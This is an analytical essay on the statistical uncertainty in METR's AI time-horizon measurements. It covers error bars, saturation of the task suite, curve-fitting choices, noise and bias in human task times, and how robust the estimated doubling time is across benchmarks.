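If two equally capable models each have error bars of a factor of two in either direction, and their errors are independent, chance can make their scores differ by a factor of up to 2.7. That limit falls to 2.0 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.55 if the correlation is 0.8. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa says only that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", which suggests a moderate correlation.

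It is probably strongest between models of similar ability, because their horizons depend on the same tasks. Whether GPT-4's horizon is three minutes or six depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and those tasks reveal little about a model with a horizon of five hours. The changes in horizons when METR moved to TH1.1 fit this explanation. In METR's comparison of the two suites, the horizons of all five 2025 models with scores on both rose by 7% to 55%, while those of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

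The new suite therefore changed the slope as well as the level, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That is a change of about a fifth, even though one of the scores had fallen by more than half. The slope is more stable than the individual scores because errors shared across the scores cancel out, and because scores have doubled more than six times since GPT-4, so a shift of one doubling at one end is relatively small.

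### What happens when models reach the top of the suite

Saturation widens the error bars on METR's suite, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it pushes the scores together. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise any further.

Estimating a model's horizon requires both successes on shorter tasks, which show that the horizon cannot be much lower than the estimate, and failures on longer tasks, which show that it cannot be much higher. As the model begins to solve the longest tasks, fewer failures remain to show how high the horizon could be.

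| Model and suite | Horizon | 95% range | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The error bar for o3 is nearly symmetric on the log scale because the suite contains plenty of tasks that o3 fails. On the old suite, the bar for Opus 4.5 extended much further up than down. METR then increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of Opus 4.5's range fell from 11 times the bottom to 4.3 times. Opus 4.6 arrived soon afterwards, and its range is wide again, with the top 12 times the bottom.

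Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. If each of these five were the only task in its family, about a quarter of bootstrap redraws would leave out at least three of them, and the estimated horizon would jump in those redraws.

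The fitted curves show the same problem. For o3, a curve with a β of 0.86 falls to a predicted success rate of about 9% at 30 hours, so nearly all of its descent lies within the range of the tasks. For Opus 4.6, the curve is still at about 37% at 30 hours, so most of its lower half is extrapolated beyond the longest task.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's horizon from the 14.5 hours METR first published to 8 or 20 hours. Such a result shows that the model can do long tasks, but the exact number means little. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but the long tasks the model did solve persuaded her to abandon her January forecast. Her median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and she now guessed more than 100.

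By then METR had written, in its *February 2026 progress report*, that TH1.1 was nearly saturated and that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour.

METR kept testing new models on the old suite for a while, but changed how it presented the results. On 8 May 2026 it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and added a notice to its page of current figures that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Sixteen hours is only 0.9 doublings below the length of the longest tasks. The page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR also cites its limited capacity, so saturation may not be the reason these horizons are missing.

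In November, METR raised the limit on the horizons it can measure by introducing a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the updated chart, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. TH1.1 could not have measured a 40-hour horizon.

### How the choice of curve changes the score

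The same successes and failures can produce different horizons. The penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 is one example. Before then, the fitting program maximized

C × log-likelihood − Σβ²

with *C* set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results, and the second term is the penalty, which counts against steep curves. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to keep a fit from chasing noise.

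A small change in steepness can change the horizon a lot. Suppose we know from a strong model's results that it succeeds 80% of the time on 70-minute tasks, but we know little about how it does on much longer ones. A curve through that point with a β of 0.60 crosses 50% at about 12 hours, while one with a β of 0.55 crosses at about 14.5 hours. Most of a weak model's results are on tasks longer than its horizon, so a shallower curve tends to cross 50% at a shorter length. The penalty therefore pushed the horizons of strong and weak models in opposite directions. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models. METR removed the penalty's effect by raising *C* to 100,000.

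After this correction, Barry looked for other choices that might matter as much. One problem was that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as one it gave a 50% chance. Such failures therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower, and it again crosses 50% at a longer task length.

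Barry tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from the published 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model was affected this strongly, because Opus 4.6 had the fewest failures on long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

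Barry then fitted Opus 4.6's results in about a dozen ways. Some kept the logistic curve but capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, or measured the fit by squared error, which penalizes surprising failures less. Others used a curve with thicker tails, or averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. The 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about two. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

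This spread is much smaller than the factor of 12 between the ends of the model's error bar, and Barry considers the choice of tasks the more important source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for example, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. But most of the alternative curves lower the score. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35%, so 12 hours is towards the high end of what the results support.

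METR's Barry used cross-validation to find out which curve predicts best. For each model and each task family, he fitted the curve without that family and then predicted the model's results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve whose slope, β, is the same for all models, so that only the horizon differs. METR's published method estimates a separate β for each model. With so few tasks, the noise in those estimates worsens predictions more than the extra flexibility improves them.

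Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a different division of the task families, and the common slope again did better, on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They adopted it as the baseline for their own work, which relaxes the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

With a common slope, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours. There is a good argument for this lower figure. Opus 4.6's own results contain little information about how quickly its success rate falls on long tasks, and a common slope adds information from models whose limits the suite does capture. This assumes that Opus 4.6 resembles those models, which cross-validation cannot confirm for tasks longer than 30 hours because the suite has none.

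The common slope also makes models easier to rank, because the model with the longer horizon has the higher predicted success rate at every task length. When two curves have different slopes, they cross, so one model can have the longer 50% horizon and the other the longer 80% horizon. Kwa also notes that with separate slopes, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens its whole curve.

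### What to ask for before comparing two models

Two time horizons are comparable only if they come from the same task suite and fitting method, with equally good scaffolds. Even METR's own figures are not always comparable. Its figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes the March correction, but its January figure of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 does not.

The two models' scores differ by 1.2 doublings. If their errors were independent, chance could produce a gap of up to about 1.7 doublings between two equally good models. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, that limit would be about 1.1, and the difference would barely count as real. We can't tell from the separate error bars which case applies, because METR runs the bootstrap for each model on its own.

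A paired comparison removes the effect of task difficulty by averaging the differences between two models' success rates on each task. METR used this method to compare Vivaria and Inspect. o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (range 49 to 171) under Vivaria and 78 minutes (range 39 to 150) under Inspect. Those ranges overlap too much to distinguish the two results, but the paired test showed that both o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria.

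Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose one model's average success rate over 79 families is eight points higher than another's, and each model's rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 40 points. An unpaired comparison has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.8 across families, a paired comparison has a margin of less than six points, so the lead is clear.

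Such a test should use the family as its unit, for the same reason that the bootstrap starts by resampling families. When Nguyen and Fithian compare statistical models, they treat their data as 79 families instead of thousands of runs. METR's test of Vivaria and Inspect used single tasks as the unit, which probably makes its results look somewhat more certain than they are.

A paired test shows which model did better, but not how much longer its horizon is. To estimate that, an analyst can repeatedly resample the task families and tasks, using the same sample for both models, and each time refit both curves and record the ratio of the two horizons. The range of those ratios is an error bar for the improvement. For models with horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks, the upper end of that range will still be very uncertain, because pairing doesn't make up for the shortage of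 tasks long enough that both models fail.

The comparison also has to include all the tasks. METR lists six public tasks on which Opus 4.5 did not always succeed. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them, including two on which Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% and 100% of its runs. Both models always failed the sixth. Because the list includes only tasks that Opus 4.5 failed at least once, it leaves out any task on which Opus 4.5 was perfect and Opus 4.6 was not. Four of the five improvements also come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems where much of the work is optimization. They are good evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at that kind of work, but weaker evidence that its horizon has doubled.

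## Errors in the human task times behind the scale

METR's error bars treat the recorded human times as exact, although any error in those times carries over to the horizons.

### Where the times come from

People attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually gets about four attempts, and only the successful ones enter the geometric mean. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

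The human task times are least reliable for the longest tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. TH1 had less than half as many tasks of that length, but METR timed people on six.

Cost is the main obstacle to timing people on long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. People also often fail long tasks. In the original study by Kwa and colleagues, some gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours.

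### How far off a recorded time can be

Alexander Barry of METR measured the noise in timed attempts by estimating how widely people's times scatter around the average on tasks that several people had completed. He measured the noise in expert estimates by comparing estimates written before anyone had completed the task with the measured times. He concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

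The table uses the standard deviations from his simulations. The row for four attempts follows from them, because averaging four independent attempts halves the error on the log scale.

| Source of the recorded time | Standard deviation in doublings | 80% fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean of four attempts | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Expert estimate | 1.5 | 3.8 |

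By this measure, an expert's estimate is about as informative as half a timed attempt. Estimates for the longest tasks could be less informative than that, because Barry could check estimates only on tasks that people later completed. Experts may find it harder to judge the length of a task that nobody has finished.

### Why the longest times are probably too long

Random errors make some recorded times too long and others too short, but overestimates are more common among the longest recorded times. A task recorded at 16 hours may really take 16 hours, or it may take six and the expert overestimated. The second case is common when the suite has many more six-hour tasks than 40-hour tasks that could be underestimated as 16. The winner's curse inflates the scores of record-setting models in the same way.

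Suppose the true task lengths in a suite centre on one hour and have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings. A recorded time of 16 hours is four doublings above the centre. If it comes from an expert with an error of 1.5 doublings, the best guess for the true length is

4 × 2.5² / (2.5² + 1.5²) = 2.9 doublings above one hour

which is about 7.7 hours, or half the recorded time. If four people had averaged 16 hours, the best guess would be about 14. The spread of true lengths in this example is an assumption, but the contrast shows why it matters that experts supplied 26 of the 31 longest times.

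Noise also flattens the success curve, because models fail some hard tasks that are mislabeled as short and complete some easy tasks that are mislabeled as long. Barry therefore expects the noise to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to reduce 80% horizons in general. The penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 had the same effects.

His simplest check was to cap every task's recorded time at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, and he takes this as evidence that the high scores don't come from gross overestimates of long tasks. The evidence is weak because, with every task capped at eight hours, any longer horizon is pure extrapolation. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates that fall below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

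### Adding noise to estimate the effect of noise

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", is a statistical method that relies on this. Barry's METR note applies it as follows:

1. Take the noise levels in the table above as known.
2. Multiply each recorded time by a random factor whose variance on the log scale is λ times that of the noise already present. At λ = 1, this adds as much noise again. (Barry left the tasks of a few seconds unchanged, because METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.)
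3. Create 200 such datasets for each value of λ, and refit the model's horizon on each.
4. Fit a curve to the way the horizon changes as λ rises, and extend it back to λ = −1.

Variances of independent errors add up, so the total noise is 1 + λ times the original amount, and λ = −1 corresponds to none. Barry's curve has the form

horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(cλ)

where *c* measures how strongly the horizon responds. The noise-free horizon is then the published one times e^(−c). For Claude Opus 4.6, the method reduces the published 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies a *c* of 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would on average have raised the horizon to about 19 hours.

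Barry repeated the calculation with other success curves, and with only the tasks that METR keeps private.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | Adjusted horizon, all tasks | Adjusted horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as published | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, success rate capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
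| Weibull, a curve from survival statistics | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

He concludes that, under the current logistic model, correcting for the noise might lower the score by 25–40%. The common-slope estimate barely changes because it was already lower, at a little over eight hours. On the full suite, the four curves give horizons of about 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction and 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it. The corrections for noise and for the choice of curve therefore overlap, and applying both in full would lower the score too far.

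The result is much less certain than it looks when stated in hours and minutes. Step 4 extends a curve into a region where there can be no data, and a curve of another shape would give a different value. When Barry's simulations added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. METR has only one set of recorded times, so the noise in it may have left the score of Opus 4.6 unchanged or more than doubled it. Barry says he cannot rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

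SIMEX also corrects only for random errors. If experts consistently overestimate long tasks, or consistently underestimate them, adding random noise will not reveal it.

The noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so it inflates only the newest scores and makes the fitted trend too steep. The effect on a series of several years is still small. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with the published score and 4.5 months with the adjusted one.

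### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis carries the uncertainty in the human times through to both the horizons and the doubling time. It accounts for the small number of attempts behind each average, the tasks that no person completed, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out.

Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for individual models by 14%. If that applies on the log scale, an error bar of a factor of two in each direction becomes a factor of 2.2. The increase is small, even though a single expert estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three, because a horizon depends on dozens of tasks and independent errors largely cancel. If 30 tasks each have an independent error of 1.5 doublings (about a factor of three), the error in their average is less than 0.3 doublings.

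Errors that all tasks share do not cancel. The systematic error in this analysis moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. The error mostly shifts the level of the trend rather than its slope, so the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

### What failed attempts reveal about task length

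METR averages only successful attempts, which tends to select the people who were fast. If a task would take five people 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the limit is eight hours, only three of them finish. The geometric mean of their times is four hours, while the geometric mean for all five would have been eight.

One remedy is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient's outcome is known. It treats a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

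METR had reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Thomas Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and that survival analysis would lengthen the recorded times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that METR gives its data on human failure rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If someone gives up out of boredom after three hours, we learn little about how long the task takes. If many failures were like this, the right correction is smaller than 28–47%, but it is unlikely to be zero.

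This correction goes in the opposite direction from Barry's. Raising his adjusted 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 by 28–47% gives roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published 12. The calculation is crude because the two analyses use different methods, but it shows that we can't infer from a list of known flaws whether the published score is too high or too low.

A rise of 28–47% is about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings. If the rise grew steadily from 28% for the oldest of the six models to 47% for the newest, their doubling time would change by only about 3%.

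### Whom METR timed, and how it paid them

Witkin makes a harsher criticism in *Against the METR graph*, that the sample of people timed was far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general. He notes that the times for HCAST, the collection behind most tasks longer than a minute, came from 140 people whom METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. They made 563 attempts, and the original study used 286 successful ones for 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin also objects that hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly.

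The pay scheme was less perverse than Witkin suggests. People earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two possible bonuses. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate times that average. On a task that averaged four hours, someone paid $50 an hour could earn another $50 by deliberately taking an extra hour, but would risk losing a $200 speed bonus. Witkin's objection still applies to people who had no hope of being the fastest.

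The sample is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a horizon as the working time of a typical engineer. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the people METR hired. He also notes that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher than geometric ones. Both choices distort the trend much less, provided that they affect short and long tasks alike.

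The human task times cannot be mostly noise, because they account for about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks, and random errors would only weaken that correlation. The scale could still be distorted despite the high correlation. If every recorded time above an hour were stretched smoothly, the tasks would stay in the same order and the correlation would hardly change.

According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the people METR timed on the RE-Bench research problems, which are among the longest tasks, could use AI assistance. This may have made those tasks look shorter than they are for an unaided person, which would lower the estimated horizons of the models strong enough to complete them.

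### Errors that grow with task length

Smooth growth in an error does limited harm to a long trend. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks, and the overstatement grows steadily on the log scale until the longest tasks are too long by a factor of *k*. If the horizons rise through *R* recorded doublings, the true rise is only *R* − log₂ *k*, so

true doubling time = measured doubling time × R / (R − log₂ k)

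The task lengths in METR's original suite spanned a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the human times for the longest tasks were overstated threefold, the true range would be 11.7 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about eight months. A tenfold overstatement would lengthen it to 9.3 months, and a hundredfold overstatement to 14. This is why Kwa thinks that even errors correlated with task length would not affect the doubling time much.

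The untested bias that ErnestScribbler suggested would act in the other direction. If the people METR timed on hard tasks were twice as fast as those it timed on easy ones, the true rise would be one doubling larger, and a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of 6.5 months. Checking this would require knowing who made each attempt, to compare how the same people performed on easy and hard tasks. HCAST has only about four attempts per person, so the comparison might still be imprecise.

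In the METR note, Kwa reports a stronger objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error would affect only the last few doublings, which recent models have just passed through, instead of being spread over 13.

The next table shows the difference if recorded times are accurate up to one hour and increasingly too long above that, reaching two or three times the true time at eight hours. The first row uses only the oldest and newest scores.

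| Models | Recorded doubling time | If eight-hour tasks are overstated twofold | If overstated threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2019–2025 | 6.1 months | 6.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Six models, 2023–2025 | 4.5 months | 5.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Four models, 2025 | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.5 months |

A twofold overstatement changes the longest trend by about 7%, within the 10% that ErnestScribbler found, but it lengthens the doubling time for 2025 by half. A threefold overstatement would more than double the 2025 doubling time and erase any sign that 2025 was faster than earlier years. The long-run doubling time can therefore be robust even though the estimate of the recent pace depends heavily on a few dozen expert guesses.

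Those guesses would have to err in the same direction on average, and the scatter in Barry's comparison does not show that they do. If experts instead underestimate long tasks, for instance by overlooking what can go wrong in a two-day project, then progress in 2025 was faster than METR measured.

Testing this would cost far less than building a new suite. Barry's noise levels imply that one successful attempt on each of 15 tasks that now have only an estimate would let METR determine the experts' average error to within a factor of about two. At 16 hours per task and $50 to $100 an hour, those attempts would cost $12,000 to $24,000, before bonuses and failed attempts. The analysis would have to include the failed attempts too, or the new times would again come only from people fast enough to finish.

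## Re-estimating the trend with other tasks, models and methods

Fitting a trend to time horizons requires choosing a task suite, a success threshold, a starting date and a way of weighting the tasks. A confidence interval is conditional on one set of choices, but other analysts could reasonably choose differently. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst refits the trend under each reasonable alternative and reports the spread of doubling times.

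The simplest way to re-estimate the trend is to leave out one item at a time, such as a model. For the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time on TH1.1 is 4.5 months. Dropping any one of the four 2025 models gives 4.5 or 4.6 months. Dropping the first version of GPT-4 gives 3.7 months, and dropping the second gives 5.0. Using all six models' scores from the older suite, TH1, gives 5.6 months, so changing the suite affects the estimate more than dropping any single model.

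### Which choices move the trend

Kwa and colleagues ran a larger analysis in 2025 to see how far the date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon could move. They changed one thing at a time, either resampling the tasks, runs or models, multiplying every human task time by a random factor typical of the variation between people, or switching between ten combinations of settings for the curve fit and the task weights. For each kind of change, they made 10,000 random alterations, refitted the trend each time and recorded when it reached one month.

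The middle 80% of those dates covered about two years, centred on mid-2029. The fit was not sensitive to the settings. The choice of period affected the date most. Using only the seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 moved it to around 2027, a shift about as large as the 80% range.

This kind of analysis measures only the effects of the changes that researchers chose to test. For example, applying random factors to the human times could not reveal a tendency to overestimate the times for all the long tasks. Kwa and colleagues also say that most of their uncertainty is about two questions outside the analysis: whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the pace of progress will change.

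They also tried many changes of method, including replacing the average human time with the fastest or slowest, removing the RE-Bench research problems, and using estimated training dates instead of release dates. They describe the results as largely robust. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, and the 50% horizon every 207. For models released since 2023, tested without the shortest tasks, the doubling time was 172 days, within the margin of error.

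Partial credit made more difference. When Kwa and colleagues used each task's score instead of counting it as a success or failure, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this also makes the slope too steep, because longer tasks more often allow partial credit.

Later refits mostly agree with METR's estimates. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only its private tasks, and most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, but using the lower figure only lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.3 months to 4.5. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* drops the logistic curve and assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Its doubling times for the 80% horizon are 111 to 121 days.

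*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of the people METR timed. A model's horizon is then the task length up to which it is more reliable than those people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The reason is geometric. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the point where two falling curves cross. If the model's curve has steepness β and the human curve has a shallower steepness β_H, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by

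β / (β − β_H) doublings

If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing point doubles 3.6 times for each doubling of the ordinary horizon, which is the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9. At 80% as steep, it would double five times. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people failed long tasks, and METR's data on this are poor. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours for people. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

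### The change of task suite as a retest

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 was a natural retest, because METR measured many of the same models again on a partly different set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, which left 102 of the 228 tasks unchanged. Single horizons moved by as much as 57%, but the doubling times moved much less:

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 (95% range) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% range) |
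|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 scores for the three oldest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure is less impressive than it looks, because the three oldest models strongly influence the slope and have the same scores in both fits. In a series of nine models (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the six above), revising only the six newer models' scores would shorten the doubling time from 196 days only to 191. If the three oldest models' scores had also halved on the new suite, roughly as those of the two versions of GPT-4 did, the doubling time would have fallen to about 175 days.

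The estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is a fairer test. It fell by a fifth to 131 days, which is just inside TH1's 95% range. But that range describes what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks. METR points out that the two suites overlap substantially, so their estimates should agree more closely than this.

METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two doubling times describe slightly different populations of software tasks, and neither is wrong. As an estimate of the pace of progress in software engineering, either one could be off by about 20% because of the choice of tasks, and possibly by more if the tasks don't resemble real work.

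### A faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified from published results for six models, from GPT-4 1106 to o1. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of the same six models double every 155 days, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

The human times probably do. Annotators had sorted the bugs into broad categories by how long they would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues counted each bug in the shortest category, under 15 minutes, as a 3.9-minute task. They also had people without that familiarity fix four of these bugs, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two bugs from the one-to-four-hour category each took between two and three hours, close to the assumed two.

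The scale was therefore too short by a factor of eight at the bottom and about right at the top. The weakest models had horizons of about a minute on SWE-bench, compared with six to nine minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench. Correcting the scale with a line through these two categories raises the doubling time from 70 days to between 110 and 170 days, depending on how we treat tasks shorter than four minutes. Six bugs are too few for a precise correction, but they are enough to show that SWE-bench doesn't contradict METR's trend and can't confirm it to better than a factor of 1.5.

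### Benchmarks from other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and website use. Most of these benchmarks publish only each model's overall percentage score. For them, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

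Horizons for science, mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter but grew at similar rates. The trend was slowest for Tesla's driver-assistance software, whose driving time between human interventions doubled about every 20 months.

METR checked its shortcut on benchmarks with more detailed results. On its own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the shortcut overestimated the growth. Success there falls more steeply with task length than METR had assumed, so a given rise in the overall success rate means a smaller gain in horizon than the shortcut estimates.

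METR also left out benchmarks on which length hardly predicts difficulty. On questions about videos, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of ability. Excluding such benchmarks is sensible, but the study therefore shows how fast horizons grow where they can be measured, not how fast AI improves in every field.

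### Whether shared flaws could produce the agreement

In the discussion of his Transformer article, Witkin rejects these replications. He argues that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults as METR's, and sometimes worse ones. He says that people often guessed the task lengths, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. He concludes that with so many correlated errors, the benchmarks' agreement is not evidence that METR's result is robust.

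He is right about the guesses. Thomas Kwa supplied many of the human times himself:

| Data | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| MATH, contest problems | Kwa's own times on 28 problems, of which he solved 24 |
| Mock AIME, a mathematics exam | An estimate of how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 problems |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's approximate times on similar problems while preparing for job interviews |
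| GPQA Diamond, science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld, visual computer use | The length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Distance driven, converted to time at assumed speeds |

Correlated errors also make averaging nine benchmarks much less informative than if the errors were independent. If each pair of benchmarks had errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average of all nine would be only as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones.

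The usual reply is that a flaw creates a slope only if its effect grows over time. To make a true doubling time of eight months look like four, a shared flaw would have to inflate scores by a further factor of 2.8 every year.

This is a good answer to the complaint about realism, and some evidence supports it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or a changing environment. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Witkin objects that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half overall, and that METR should have made this its main result. That would fairly describe what the models could do, but a low success rate does not imply slow growth. However, the evidence does not cover very messy work, since no task scored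 above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

The reply fails when task lengths are guessed. On SWE-bench, the annotators' errors did not change over time, but they roughly halved the measured doubling time because they were larger for short tasks than for long ones. On LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed that hard problems take five times as long as easy ones. METR notes that for success to fall with length as it does on METR's tasks, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long. METR considers that unlikely, but a 40-fold ratio would shorten a doubling time of four months to 1.7 months.

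Doubling times of two to six months agree about as closely as anyone could expect from scales this uncertain. The errors come from different guesses about different kinds of task, so there is no obvious reason for them to bias every doubling time in the same direction. Training for benchmarks is a more serious problem because it can affect all the doubling times at once and can increase with each generation of models.

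### Success rates on real research work

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems, because employees actually needed the tasks done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

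These percentages can be converted into a growth rate. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. On METR's tasks, the odds typically fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. If the same holds at OpenAI, the horizon grew by 1.7 to 2.1 doublings in seven months, or one doubling every 3.3 to 4.0 months. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months is in the middle of that range.

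In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

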